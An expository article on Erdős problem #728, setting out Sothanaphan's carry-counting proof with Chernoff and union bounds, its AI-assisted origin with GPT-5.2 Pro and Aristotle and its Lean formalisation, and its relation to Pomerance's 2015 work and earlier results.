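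For k = 1, the same reasoning proves that m + 1 always divides C(2m,m). If p^J divides m + 1, then the last J digits of m in base p are all p − 1, and each produces a carry when m is added to itself. This also works for p = 2, since 1 + 1 = 2 produces a carry. The quotients C(2m,m)/(m+1) are the Catalan numbers. In 2015, Pomerance used this proof that they are integers as the starting point for larger k.

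The argument covers even the largest primes that matter. A prime between m + 1 and m + k that is larger than k divides C(m+k,k), so it must also divide C(2m,m). For m = 6 and k = 3, the only such prime is 7. It is larger than 2k = 6, and adding 6 + 6 in base 7 produces a carry, so 7 divides C(12,6) = 924.

The threshold 2k cannot be lowered in general. Suppose that p = 2k − 1 is prime, and let m = k − 1. Then m + k = p, so C(m+k,k) = C(p,k) is divisible by p. But 2m = p − 1 < p, so p does not divide (2m)! and therefore does not divide C(2m,m). For example, if k = 3, then p = 5 and m = 2, and C(5,3) = 10 does not divide C(4,2) = 6.

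The step about the last digit fails when p is less than 2k, because i can then be larger than p/2, which makes p − i too small to produce a carry. This explains the failure for m = 6 and k = 4. The block 7, 8, 9, 10 contains a multiple of 5 at i = 4, so the last base-5 digit of 6 is 5 − 4 = 1. In base 5, 6 is written as 11, which doubles to 22 without a carry. If p is at most k, then i can have two or more digits in base p, and several of the last digits of m may be too small to carry.

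So only the primes up to 2k remain. For m near 10¹⁰⁰ and k = 2302, that means a little over 600 primes, those up to 4604. The same m must satisfy the inequality for all of them.

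## Small primes and the counting argument that finds m

Primes above 2k satisfy V_p(m,k) ≤ κ_p(m) for every m, but smaller primes may not. Fix a constant c > 0, take a large number M, and let k = ⌊c log M⌋. It remains to find one m between M and 2M that satisfies the inequality at every prime p ≤ 2k.

The inequality can fail in two ways, and both occur with small numbers. Let k = 10 and p = 13. The inequality fails for 32 of the 1,001 values of m from 1000 to 2000. For 28 of these, adding m to itself in base 13 produces no carry, but the block m+1, …, m+10 contains a multiple of 13. One example is m = 1017, whose block ends at 1027 = 13·79. The other four failures are at m = 1004, 1005, 1006 and 1007. Doubling any of them in base 13 produces only one carry, but their blocks contain 1014 = 6·13², so V_13 = 2.

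Sothanaphan rules out each kind of failure with a condition on m. For each prime p up to 2k, m must have plenty of large digits in base p, and its block must contain no multiple of an unusually high power of p (a spike). A counting argument then shows that few m break either condition for even one of these primes.

### The digit condition and the spike condition

Every large digit of m, meaning one that is at least p/2, produces a carry when m is doubled. The proof counts large digits only among the last L_p digits of m, where

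L_p = ⌊0.9 log M/log p⌋.

This covers roughly the last nine tenths of the base-p digits of a number near M. The count excludes the leading digits because they are not evenly distributed. In decimal, for example, the numbers from 1000 to 1999 all begin with 1, while their last two digits take each of the hundred possible values ten times. Since p^(L_p) is at most M^0.9, the last L_p digits cycle through all their possible values at least about M^0.1 times between M and 2M. Any fixed proportion below 1 would work in place of nine tenths.

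Let θ(p) be the proportion of the p possible digits that are large, which is 1/2 for p = 2, (p − 1)/(2p) for odd p and never less than 1/3. The expected number of large digits among the last L_p is then

μ_p = L_p·θ(p).

The digit condition at p is that at least μ_p/2 of the last L_p digits of m are large, where μ_p is the expected number of large digits among them. Requiring μ_p large digits would rule out about half of all m at each prime, which is far too many when m must satisfy the condition at many primes. The weaker requirement rules out very few m and still guarantees many carries.

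For the spike condition, let J_p = ⌊log k/log p⌋, the largest j for which p^j is at most k. Any k consecutive integers include a multiple of p^(J_p), so V_p(m,k) is at least J_p for every m, and the limit on V_p has to be higher than that. Each further factor of p is less likely than the one before. For p^j larger than k, only about k in every p^j values of m have a multiple of p^j in their block. The spike condition at p is

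V_p(m,k) < J_p + t, where t = ⌈10 log log M⌉.

The allowance t must grow with M so that spikes become rare, but it must stay well below the number of carries. The iterated logarithm meets both conditions because it tends to infinity, but extremely slowly. For M = 10¹⁰⁰, t is 55, and for M = 10²⁰⁰⁰ it is only 85.

### From the two conditions to the inequality

Let X_p(m) be the number of large digits among the last L_p base-p digits of m. If m meets both conditions at p, then

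V_p(m,k) < J_p + t ≤ μ_p/2 ≤ X_p(m) ≤ κ_p(m).

The spike condition gives the leftmost inequality. The digit condition gives μ_p/2 ≤ X_p(m), and X_p(m) ≤ κ_p(m) because large digits produce carries. Both sides of the remaining inequality, J_p + t ≤ μ_p/2, depend only on p, c and M, not on m, and it has to hold for every prime p ≤ 2k at once.

It does hold when M is large enough. Rounding down costs less than 1, so L_p is greater than 0.9 log M/log p − 1. Also, θ(p) is at least 1/3, and p is at most 2k ≤ 2c log M. Therefore

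μ_p/2 ≥ (1/6)·(0.9 log M/log(2c log M) − 1).

For fixed c, the right-hand side grows like log M/log log M. On the left, J_p is at most log k/log 2 and t is less than 10 log log M + 1, so J_p + t is at most a constant times log log M. The ratio of the right side to the left is therefore at least a constant times log M/(log log M)², which tends to infinity. So once M is large enough, depending on c, the threshold inequality J_p + t ≤ μ_p/2 holds for all primes p ≤ 2k.

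The argument relies on k being only logarithmic in size. A larger prime p gives m fewer base-p digits, and so fewer chances to carry. But the largest prime that matters is only about 2c log M, whose logarithm is close to log log M, so even in that base m has about log M/log log M digits. The permitted power of p, by contrast, increases only with log log M.

### Counting remainders

It remains to show that some m meets all the conditions at once. Each condition depends only on the remainder of m modulo a power of p. For the digit condition, that power is p^(L_p), because the remainder consists of the last L_p base-p digits of m. For the spike condition, it is p^(J_p+t), because m + i is a multiple of that power exactly when m leaves the same remainder as −i.

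For any divisor Q, the integers with a given remainder are Q apart. If N of them lie between M and 2M, then (N − 1)Q ≤ M, so N is at most M/Q + 1. A set of R remainders therefore accounts for at most

R·(M/Q + 1) = M·(R/Q) + R

values of m in the interval. The main term says that the share of such m is about R/Q, the share of remainders in the set. The additional R is there because the interval need not consist of a whole number of complete cycles of length Q. Sothanaphan allows 2R here, which makes no difference to the result.

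For example, the last four digits of a number in base 3 are its remainder modulo 81. Of the 81 remainders, 2⁴ = 16 contain no digit 2. With M = 1000, the bound is 16·(1000/81 + 1), so at most 213 values of m from 1000 to 2000 have no 2 among their last four digits. The exact number is 199.

### Too few large digits

The share of remainders modulo p^(L_p) with at most μ_p/2 large digits is the probability that L_p independent digits, each large with probability θ(p), include no more than half the expected number. Chernoff's bound is the standard estimate for such a probability. Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, proves that for a sum X of independent variables, each equal to 1 with the same probability and otherwise 0, with mean μ,

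P(X ≤ (1 − δ)μ) ≤ e^(−δ²μ/2) for 0 < δ < 1.

With δ = 1/2 this is e^(−μ/8).

To prove the case needed here, we give each remainder the weight 2^(−X), where X is its number of large digits. Each digit multiplies the weight by 1/2 if it is large, which has probability θ, and by 1 otherwise, so its average factor is 1 − θ/2. Since the L digits are independent, the average weight over all remainders is (1 − θ/2)^L. This is at most e^(−θL/2) = e^(−μ/2), because 1 − x ≤ e^(−x).

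A remainder with at most μ/2 large digits has weight at least 2^(−μ/2). If such remainders make up a share s of the total, they alone contribute at least s·2^(−μ/2) to the average. Hence

s ≤ 2^(μ/2)·e^(−μ/2) = e^(−(1 − log 2)μ/2),

which is about e^(−0.153μ) and so a little better than e^(−μ/8).

For four base-3 digits, μ is 4/3 and Chernoff's bound is about 0.85, although only 16/81 of the remainders, or about 0.20, have no large digit. The bound is poor for such short strings, but it shrinks exponentially with the number of digits and is below one in ten million for 400 base-3 digits.

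The set of remainders that break the digit condition at p thus has at most p^(L_p)·e^(−μ_p/8) members. By the remainder count, the number of m between M and 2M that break it is at most

M·e^(−μ_p/8) + M^0.9.

The second term comes from the incomplete cycle. Keeping p^(L_p) below M^0.9 ensures that this term is negligible beside M.

### Spikes

If m breaks the spike condition at p, then one of m + 1, …, m + k is a multiple of Q = p^(J_p+t). This leaves only k possible remainders for m modulo Q, those of −1, −2, …, −k. The number of such m between M and 2M is therefore at most k·(M/Q + 1). By the choice of J_p, k is less than p^(J_p+1), so k/Q is less than p^(1−t), and the count is below

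M·p^(1−t) + k.

This is largest for p = 2. Since t is at least 10 log log M, 2^(−t) is at most (log M)^(−6.9). There are fewer than 2c log M primes up to 2k, so 2^(−t) times the number of these primes is still small.

The factor 10 in t is larger than necessary. The bounds p^(1−t) fall so quickly as p increases that their sum over all primes tends to 0 whenever t tends to infinity. Sothanaphan's later refinement of the argument uses t = ⌈log log M⌉.

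In proving a related divisibility result, Pomerance uses a different threshold, treating a power of p as too high when it exceeds k³. Each of the k members of the block is a multiple of such a power for at most about one m in k³, so the share of m with a spike at p is at most about 1/k². Summed over fewer than 2k primes, this is at most about 2/k, which also tends to 0. Under this rule V_p is at most 3 log k/log p, so two carries are always enough for primes between k and 2k.

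### Adding up the failures

The number of m that break at least one condition is at most the sum of the numbers that break each condition. This is the union bound. There are fewer than 2k primes up to 2k, so the digit conditions together rule out at most

2k·M·e^(−μ/8) + 2k·M^0.9

values of m, where μ now stands for the smallest of the μ_p. The estimate used for the threshold inequality shows that this μ is at least a constant times log M/log log M. Hence e^(−μ/8) is eventually smaller than any fixed power of 1/log M, whereas k grows only like log M. The first term is therefore a vanishing share of M, and so is the second.

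The spike conditions together rule out at most

2k·M·2^(1−t) + 2k²

values of m, again a vanishing share. For large M the two totals add up to less than the M + 1 integers from M to 2M, so at least one m meets every condition. The count in fact gives much more. The share of unsuitable m tends to 0, so almost every m in the interval will do.

The argument does not require the digits of m in different bases to be independent. They can't all be, since the binary expansion of m determines its expansion in base 3. For two distinct primes p and q, the Chinese remainder theorem shows that every combination of the last L_p digits in base p and the last L_q digits in base q occurs exactly once in any p^(L_p)·q^(L_q) consecutive integers. But that product can be close to M^1.8, and the interval has only M + 1 members. With hundreds of primes, the corresponding product is far larger.

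The union bound avoids the difficulty because it allows for the worst case, in which no m breaks two conditions and the failures exclude as many m as possible. Any overlap leaves more suitable m. The proof uses independence only between digits in the same base, which are exactly independent when m ranges over all remainders modulo a power of that base.

The counting argument can find an m with many carries in hundreds of bases at once because each condition fails for very few m. It doesn't work for Graham's question about 105, which asks for m whose doubling produces no carry in base 3, 5 or 7. Each of those three requirements fails for almost all m, so the failure rates add up to far more than 100 per cent, and the sum can't show whether any m meets all three.

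### The completed theorem

Let 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, and choose c between C₁ and C₂. For each sufficiently large M, let k = ⌊c log M⌋ and take an m between M and 2M that meets all the conditions at the primes up to 2k. Then V_p(m,k) ≤ κ_p(m) at those primes, and the argument for large primes gives the same inequality at all others. By the interval lemma, C(m+k,k) divides C(2m,m), so a!b! divides n!k! for

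n = 2m, a = m + k, b = m.

The gap a + b − n is k. Since n lies between 2M and 4M, log n exceeds log M by between log 2 and log 4. This difference and the rounding in k become negligible relative to log M as M grows, so k/log n tends to c. Therefore k lies strictly between C₁ log n and C₂ log n once M is large enough.

Both a/n and b/n tend to 1/2, so a and b eventually lie between εn and (1 − ε)n. Letting M run through the powers of 10 gives infinitely many triples, because the intervals from 10^j to 2·10^j do not overlap. This proves Sothanaphan's theorem and the version Google DeepMind formalised.

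### An example with M = 10²⁰⁰⁰ and c = 3

Here log M is about 4605.17, so k = ⌊3 log M⌋ = 13,815 and the primes to check are those up to 27,630, of which there are a little over 3,000. The value of log log M is about 8.43, which makes t = 85. The table gives the quantities in the proof for several of these primes, with μ_p/2 rounded down.

| Prime p | Digits counted, L_p | Large digits required, μ_p/2 | J_p | Limit on V_p, J_p + t | Chernoff's bound, e^(−μ_p/8) |
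|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,979 | 1,494 | 13 | 98 | below 10⁻¹⁶² |
| 3 | 3,772 | 628 | 8 | 93 | below 10⁻⁶⁸ |
| 5 | 2,575 | 515 | 5 | 90 | below 10⁻⁵⁵ |
| 101 | 898 | 222 | 2 | 87 | below 10⁻²⁴ |
| 1,009 | 599 | 149 | 1 | 86 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| near 27,600 | 405 | 101 | 0 | 85 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

In every row the required number of large digits exceeds the limit on V_p. The margin is narrowest for the largest primes, with 101 large digits against a limit of 85. The general estimate in the proof of the threshold inequality would not be enough at this scale, because it uses θ(p) ≥ 1/3 for every prime and gives a lower bound of only about 67 large digits. But θ(p) is almost exactly 1/2 near p = 27,600, and m has many more digits in base 3, where θ(3) = 1/3.

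The largest primes also account for most of the failures. If each of the roughly 3,000 primes had the highest failure rate, about 10⁻¹¹, the failure rates for the digit conditions would add up to about 3·10⁻⁸. Using 2k instead of the number of primes, as the general proof does, would give about 3·10⁻⁷.

The other contributions are tiny. For p = 2, the share of m with a spike is about 13,815/2⁹⁸, or 4·10⁻²⁶, and the larger primes add almost nothing. The incomplete cycles add less than 10⁻¹⁹⁶. So fewer than one in ten million of the m between 10²⁰⁰⁰ and 2·10²⁰⁰⁰ break any of the conditions.

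For all other m in the interval, the triple n = 2m, a = m + 13,815 and b = m satisfies the divisibility. The ratio k/log n lies between 2.998 and 3, as close to c = 3 as expected at this size.

The factor k! is necessary for all of these triples. Erdős's bound shows that a!b! can divide n! only if the gap is less than 2 log_2 n, which is below 13,292 throughout this range, but the gap k is 13,815. Since m + k has at most 6,645 binary digits, a comparison of digit sums shows that the denominator of n!/(a!b!) in lowest terms contains at least 13,815 − 6,645 = 7,170 factors of 2, while k! contains 13,804.

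### An existence proof with loose constants

The argument proves that suitable m exist by counting the unsuitable ones, without giving an example. Finding one is easy in practice. At M = 10²⁰⁰⁰, an m chosen at random from the interval fails with probability below one in ten million, and a computer can check it by writing m in about 3,000 prime bases, counting carries and looking for high prime powers in the block. But the proof gives no way to tell in advance whether a particular number, such as 10²⁰⁰⁰, is suitable.

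Sothanaphan's constants are convenient for a proof about all sufficiently large M but wasteful for actual numbers. With c = 3, the threshold inequality holds at M = 10¹⁷⁰⁰, where the largest primes require 87 large digits against a limit of 83. It fails at M = 10¹⁵⁰⁰, where the corresponding numbers are 77 and 82. The failure comes entirely from the generous allowance t. For primes between k and 2k, the block usually contains no multiple of p², so one carry is normally enough.

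The Chernoff bound e^(−μ/8) is also loose here. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) gives another standard estimate: for r < θ, the probability that at most rL of L digits are large is at most e^(−2L(r−θ)²). Taking r = θ/2 gives e^(−Lθ²/2). For the 405 digits at the largest primes in the example, this is about 10⁻²², compared with 10⁻¹¹ from the Chernoff bound. The bound on the total share of m that break a digit condition then falls from about 3·10⁻⁸ to about 3·10⁻¹⁹.

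At M = 10¹⁰⁰ with c = 10, so that k = 2302, the proof as written fails. For p = 3 it guarantees only 31 large digits, while the limit on V_3 is 62. The method still works there if Pomerance's cut-off at k³ replaces J_p + t. A prime between k and 2k then needs at most two carries, and m has at least 24 usable digits in that base. The chance that fewer than two of them are large is about 25/2²⁴, or 1.5 in a million. Adding up the exact probabilities for all the primes up to 4604, together with the spikes, shows that less than half a per cent of m are unsuitable. So almost every m between 10¹⁰⁰ and 2·10¹⁰⁰ gives a solution with a gap of nearly 10 log n.

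## What the Lean proof establishes

Sothanaphan's published proof is a translation of a Lean file that came from three days of work with two AI systems in January 2026.

### The versions of January 2026

Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes Barreto as a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. In late 2025, Barreto and Liam Price began giving ChatGPT open problems picked at random from the Erdős Problems website. For problem #728, Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro to produce an argument in ordinary mathematical prose and Aristotle to convert it into Lean. He announced the result on January 4.

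This first proof did not settle the problem. Sothanaphan's chronology describes it only as a proof of one version of the question, which the website stated vaguely at the time, and does not give the range of gaps it covered. The forum's participants thought the question was meant to cover every constant. The theorem did not, so they classed it as a partial result, though they did not object to its proof.

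On January 5, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to the version the forum had settled on, and it answered yes. Aristotle used this answer to produce a second formal proof on January 6. The same day, Boris Alexeev, another forum participant, ran Aristotle on the second proof to simplify it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* dates the proof of a "tightened version" to January 4, which seems to merge the two rounds. It adds that the AI-generated proof had some minor errors, which Aristotle fixed automatically.

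Barreto corrected a misunderstanding that the second round had started from a human's mathematical observation, and Terence Tao vouched for this. Tao says AI solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on an initial attempt. People decided which theorem was worth proving, which changed the result, but by Barreto's account they contributed no idea for the proof.

Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to extract a readable proof from Alexeev's simplified file. ChatGPT wrote much of the text, and Sothanaphan rewrote various passages and checked everything by hand, to about the standard of a journal submission. Others on the forum were making their own prose versions with other AI tools, and Tao found this rapid rewriting more interesting than the solution itself.

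Aristotle formalised the text that GPT-5.2 Pro wrote on January 5, then simplified the formal proof, and Sothanaphan and ChatGPT translated the result back into prose. The published account therefore follows the simplified Lean file, not GPT-5.2 Pro's text. Any of these steps could have changed the constants, the order of the lemmas or part of the reasoning. The account is good evidence of what the systems proved, but it does not reliably show how GPT-5.2 Pro expressed the proof or which errors Aristotle had to correct.

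### The formal statement

The main theorem in Alexeev's file is named `erdos_728_fc`. The "fc" probably stands for Formal Conjectures, the collection in which Google DeepMind published its statement of the problem. In words, that statement is as follows.

For every sufficiently small ε > 0, and for all real numbers C and C′ with 0 < C < C′, there are natural numbers a, b and n, with n positive, such that a and b are both greater than εn, a!b! divides n!(a+b−n)!, and

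n + C log n < a + b < n + C′ log n.

"Sufficiently small" applies only to ε, and the bound on ε comes before C and C′, so it cannot depend on them. This removes the ambiguity in the website's early wording. Lean checks the formula but not the English explanation beside it, which is looser. The explanation requires only that C and C′ be positive and omits C < C′, without which there might be no room for a gap between the two limits.

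Lean's convention for subtracting natural numbers could have changed the meaning of the statement without anyone noticing. The result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a + b were less than n, the factor (a+b−n)! would be 0! = 1, and the condition would become the older one that a!b! divides n!. The lower limit on the gap prevents this because it forces a + b to be greater than n. The formula states that limit using addition, so the truncated subtraction does not affect it.

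Lean also defines log 0 as 0, so for n = 0 the last condition would require a + b to be both above and below 0, which is impossible. The condition also fails for n = 1, since log 1 = 0. Every triple that satisfies the formula therefore has n at least 2, and the explicit requirement that n be positive is redundant.

### One triple for every window

For n at least 2, the last condition means that k/log n lies in the open interval (C, C′), called a window here. The theorem provides one triple for each window, and the formula allows that triple to be a trivial solution.

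For C = 10 and C′ = 11, the choice a = b = n = 36 gives a gap of k = 36. Since log 36 is about 3.58, k/log n is about 10.05, which lies in the window between C and C′. The divisibility holds because both sides are 36!·36!, so a formal statement about this one window would have a one-line proof.

This happens for many windows. When a = b = n, the ratio k/log n is n/log n, which has its smallest value, about 2.731, at n = 3. It then increases by less than 1/4 at each step from n to n + 1, because its derivative, (log n − 1)/(log n)², is never more than 1/4. So every window that is wider than 1/4 and extends above 2.74 contains n/log n for some n.

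Narrower windows can fall between two successive values of the ratio. The ratio is about 3.107 for n = 5 and 3.349 for n = 6, and it is never between 3.15 and 3.30. It also misses every window below 2.73. The theorem covers all of these windows, so the solutions with a = b = n are not enough to prove it.

The same applies to every solution in which a or b is at least n. Suppose that a ≥ n. Then

k = a + b − n ≥ b > εn.

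But k is also less than C′ log n, so n/log n must be less than C′/ε, which is true for only finitely many n. For ε = 0.01 and C′ = 11, these are the n below about 10,150. Each n allows only finitely many pairs a and b, because their sum is less than n + C′ log n. Solutions of this kind therefore produce only finitely many values of k/log n in the window, and some smaller window inside it avoids them all. When applied to that smaller window, the theorem must give a triple with both a and b below n. The argument also covers the trivial solutions with b = n − 1 or b = n − 2, where the gap is greater than εn − 1 or εn − 2.

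As noted earlier, splitting a window into smaller ones gives infinitely many triples. Each n allows only finitely many pairs (a, b), so the triples include arbitrarily large n. For large n, the lower limits on a and b, combined with the logarithmic gap, imply the repaired question's upper limit with a slightly smaller ε. For example, with ε = 0.01 and C′ = 11, a and b are both below 0.995n for n ≥ 22,000.

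The formal statement thus implies the repaired one for small ε, but not everything that the proof gives. With a small ε, it would allow a triple in which a is nearly n and b is a small fraction of n. In the construction, both a and b are close to n/2. This fact is in the proof and in the note beside the formal statement, but not in the formal statement itself.

### From the written proof to the file

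Sothanaphan matches the lemmas of the written proof with those in Alexeev's file. Kummer's theorem was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, as `padicValNat_choose`. This version counts carries using remainders. For C(2m,m), it counts the exponents i for which twice the remainder of m modulo pⁱ is at least pⁱ, and each such i corresponds to a carry out of the last i digits. For m = 6 and p = 2, the remainders modulo 2, 4 and 8 are 0, 2 and 6. Doubled, they are 0, 4 and 12, so the condition holds for 4 and 8 but not for 2. It also fails for 16 and all higher powers, because the doubled remainder stays at 12, which is less than each of them. The count is therefore 2, which agrees with the factor 2² in C(12,6) = 924.

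The file uses this theorem in two lemmas about forced carries, one for large primes and one for small primes. The first supports `lemma_p_gt_2k`, which shows that primes above 2k do not obstruct the divisibility.

The file does, by contrast, prove Chernoff's bound itself, in `lemma_chernoff_inequality` and `lemma_chernoff_binomial`. Judging by the names of two supporting lemmas, `lemma_exp_sum_X_p` and `lemma_markov_exp`, the proof appears to follow the usual method, which is to compute the average of an exponential function of the number of large digits and then apply Markov's inequality. That inequality says that a non-negative quantity can be at least T times its average in at most a share 1/T of cases. The argument above used the same method, with the weights 2^(−X), to bound the share of remainders with few large digits.

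A step can take much more or less work in Lean than its length on paper suggests. The reformulation with two binomial coefficients has no lemma of its own, because the file handles it by rewriting the factorials inside other proofs. The threshold inequality J_p + t ≤ μ_p/2 takes only a few lines on paper, where comparing the growth of the two sides is enough. In the file it depends on a chain of lemmas, including auxiliary growth bounds, because a Lean proof of a claim "for all sufficiently large M" must include a proof of every inequality behind it.

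The written proof also differs from the file in places. The file counts the m that leave given remainders using a version of the estimate that requires the modulus to be at most M^0.9. Sothanaphan states this version, but the written proof counts the remainders directly instead of using it. Sothanaphan's threshold inequality also has a margin of 3 that the argument doesn't need, perhaps left over from an earlier version.

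For any constant c, the last major lemma, `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c`, gives an m that meets all the digit and spike conditions. The main theorem follows by choosing c between C and C′.

### What Lean can and cannot check

Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step of a formal proof follows from Lean's axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. An argument can be clumsy or hard to read and still pass, but it cannot skip a case or rely on an unproved estimate. Lean does let an author postpone a proof with the placeholder `sorry` or add new axioms, but a standard command lists any of these that a theorem depends on.

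If that list contains only Lean's usual axioms, the theorem is as certain as the axioms and the kernel, and nobody has to read the dozens of lemmas to know that it holds. Sothanaphan checked the prose by hand to make sure that it is a valid proof too. An error in the prose would not affect the Lean theorem.

Readers still have to check the statement of the theorem, because Lean can't check whether it expresses what Erdős and his co-authors meant. This takes little work here, because the formula is a few lines long and uses the factorial, divisibility and the natural logarithm, which all have standard definitions in the library. In other areas of mathematics, a statement may depend on long chains of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could turn it into a different theorem.

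The greater difficulty with problem #728 was deciding which statement to formalize. The proofs of January 4 and January 6 were both formal Lean proofs, but only the second proved the theorem the forum wanted. Without an upper limit on the gap, the statement has a one-line proof, with a = b = n, which Lean would also have accepted. The case for the repaired version rests on the 1975 text and the judgement of the people who read it. Google DeepMind is suitably cautious in its note, writing that the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

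## Earlier work and how new the proof is

Nearly every step of the January 2026 proof has a counterpart in Pomerance's 2015 paper on the divisors of C(2m,m). The main exception is the interval lemma, which takes only a few lines to prove.

### Pomerance's theorem of 2015

Since m + 1 always divides C(2m,m), Pomerance asked whether m + k always divides it for some other k. The answer is no. For k ≥ 2, let p be a prime factor of k and let m = p^j − k. The last base-p digit of m is 0, and m has at most j digits, so doubling it in base p produces at most j − 1 carries. But m + k = p^j divides C(2m,m) only if there are at least j carries. For example, k = 2 and j = 3 give m = 6, and m + k = 8 does not divide C(12,6) = 924.

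Such failures are rare. Pomerance proved that for each fixed k ≥ 1, m + k divides C(2m,m) for almost all m.

For primes p ≥ 2k, he uses the forced carries described earlier.

For smaller primes p, suppose m is at most x, and let D be the number of base-p digits of x. Pomerance sets a cut-off B = D/(5 log D). If C(2m,m) has more than B factors of p and m + k has at most B, then the power of p dividing m + k also divides C(2m,m). This can fail only if doubling m in base p produces at most B carries or m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p, one greater than p^B.

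To bound the first kind of failure, he counts strings of D digits with at most B large ones. There are at most 2D^B ways to choose the places of the large digits, and D^B = e^(D/5) by the choice of B. Once the places are fixed, each digit has at most 2p/3 possible values. The share of all p^D strings is therefore at most

2·e^(D/5)·(2/3)^D < 2·0.82^D.

The second kind of failure affects roughly one m in p^B. Since p^D is greater than x, p^B is greater than x^(1/(5 log D)), which tends to infinity with x. For a fixed k there are only finitely many primes below 2k, so the combined share of failures at these primes still tends to zero. Ford and Konyagin (2019), in *Divisibility of the central binomial coefficient C(2n,n)*, describe the exceptions as even rarer, with at most a constant times x^(1−a) of them up to x, for some a > 0 that depends on k.

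Pomerance added without proof that the product (m+1)…(m+k) divides C(2m,m) for almost all m, even if k grows with m, provided it grows slowly enough. Since C(m+k,k) divides that product, this remark already implies the divisibility used in problem #728 for slowly growing k.

### Comparing the two proofs

| | Pomerance, 2015 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisor of C(2m,m) | m + k | C(m+k,k) |
| Size of k | fixed | c log m, for any c |
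| Reduction to one member of the block | not needed | interval lemma |
| Primes above 2k | forced carries | forced carries |
| Large digits required at smaller primes | more than D/(5 log D) | at least half the expected number |
| Bound on m with too few | counting strings of digits | Chernoff's bound |
| Exponent of p treated as too high | above D/(5 log D) | J_p + t or more |
| Final step | adding up the failures | adding up the failures |

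Sothanaphan names two differences from the 2015 theorem: k grows with m, and the divisor is a binomial coefficient instead of the single factor m + k.

The growth of k turns out to need no new estimate. Pomerance's bounds for the two kinds of failure, added up over the primes below 2k, are

6k²·x^(1−1/(5 log 2k)) and 2k·x^(1−1/(5+5 log log x)).

For a block of k numbers instead of the single number m + k, the second bound gains another factor of k. When k = c log x, the powers of k contribute only a constant times (log x)². Relative to x, the other factors are about e^(−log x/(5 log log x)), which is eventually smaller than any fixed power of 1/log x. Both shares therefore still tend to 0 for every c.

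The 2015 estimates even give a stronger bound than the 2026 ones in the example with M = 10²⁰⁰⁰ and k = 13,815. They show that fewer than one m in 10²⁹ between M and 2M is unsuitable, whereas the 2026 estimates give a bound of about one in ten million. The difference arises because Pomerance requires fewer large digits. At the largest primes his cut-off is about 15, while the 2026 proof requires 101. He also uses the same cut-off for carries and for high powers of p, so he needs no separate threshold inequality.

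The change of divisor requires an extra step, the interval lemma. Without it, one could bound the number of factors of p in the block by k times the largest valuation, V_p(m,k). At p = 2, V_p(m,k) is usually a little more than log_2 k, so the method would work only for k up to about log m/log log m, just short of the range in the question. The interval lemma shows that C(m+k,k) has at most V_p(m,k) factors of p, and the 2015 estimates then prove the theorem for every constant c.

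### The solutions published in 1968

Growth at a logarithmic rate was also known before 2026. Sothanaphan reports that the solutions to Aufgabe 557 already proved that (m+1)…(m+k) divides C(2m,m) for almost all m, with k = ⌊C log m⌋ for a small constant C. The essential result for small constants was therefore published seven years before Erdős and his colleagues asked the question.

The 1968 theorem also implies Pomerance's theorem for fixed k. Once C log m exceeds k, the number m + k is one of the factors in the product, so it divides C(2m,m) whenever the product does. Pomerance does not cite Aufgabe 557, and he wrote that his results, "while not particularly deep", appeared to be new. He also proved more than this theorem, including results for k ≤ 0, and gave full proofs. But the overlap is a reason for caution about any claim of novelty in this area, because an expert published a theorem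 that follows from a solution to a journal problem nearly half a century older, and Erdős and colleagues had repeated the older result in a 1975 paper that Pomerance does cite.

Heiko Harborth proved in 1979 that, for any fixed k, almost all entries C(m,j) in Pascal's triangle are divisible by m(m−1)…(m−k+1), as Pomerance notes. So by 2015 there were several results of the form "a typical binomial coefficient is divisible by a given short product".

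The older theorems do not cover a gap of c log n with a large c. Because the limit for the product without k! is about 0.72 log m, no refinement of the 1968 theorem for almost all m could have reached the large constants. Reaching them required putting k! back into the quotient and noticing that this removes the obstacle.

### Why few carries are harder to find

Other recent work on the digits of m is about finding numbers that produce very few carries when doubled. It is motivated by Graham's question about 105, which is whether there are infinitely many m whose digits are all small in bases 3, 5 and 7.

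Pomerance gives a heuristic reason to expect that infinitely many numbers have only small digits in bases 3, 5 and 7. A random number up to x has only small digits in base 3 with probability about x^(−0.369). For bases 5 and 7 the exponents are about −0.317 and −0.288. If the three conditions were independent, a number would meet all of them with probability about x^(−0.974), so around x^0.026 numbers up to x would qualify. For x = 10¹⁰⁰ that is about 400 numbers. When 11 is added to the list of primes, the same reasoning predicts only finitely many examples, and the largest known is m = 3160.

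A proof along these lines would need to control the joint behaviour of the digits in three bases to within about one part in 10⁹⁷, because a larger error could eliminate all 400 numbers. The search for many carries does not need that accuracy, because almost every candidate works, so very crude estimates of the failures are enough.

For two odd primes, Erdős and colleagues proved in 1975 that C(2m,m) avoids both infinitely often. They did it by construction, not by counting. Bloom and Croot (2025), in *Integers with small digits in multiple bases*, illustrate the method with bases 3 and 5. Start with 3¹², which is a 1 followed by twelve zeros in base 3. In base 5 it is 114001231, and the 4 is too large. Adding 3⁹ gives 120113444 in base 5, which removes that 4 and leaves large digits only further to the right. Adding 3⁵, 3³, 3² and 3 deals with those, and the result is

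551,406 = 1001000101110 in base 3 = 120121111 in base 5.

The base-3 digits of 551406 are all 0 or 1 and its base-5 digits are all at most 2, so C(1102812,551406) is divisible by neither 3 nor 5. Erdős and colleagues used elementary number theory to show that one can always find more such numbers.

With three bases, a change that makes a digit small in one base can make digits too large in the other two, so the elementary argument no longer works. Croot and colleagues therefore allowed a few large digits. For any number of sufficiently large primes, they showed that there are infinitely many m for which each prime p divides C(2m,m) at most ε log m/log p times, where ε is a small constant. The primes must be larger when ε is smaller. Bloom and Croot removed that dependence. They chose m in long blocks of digits and used Fourier analysis to show that, for almost every block, some choice makes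 nearly all the corresponding digits small in every base at once.

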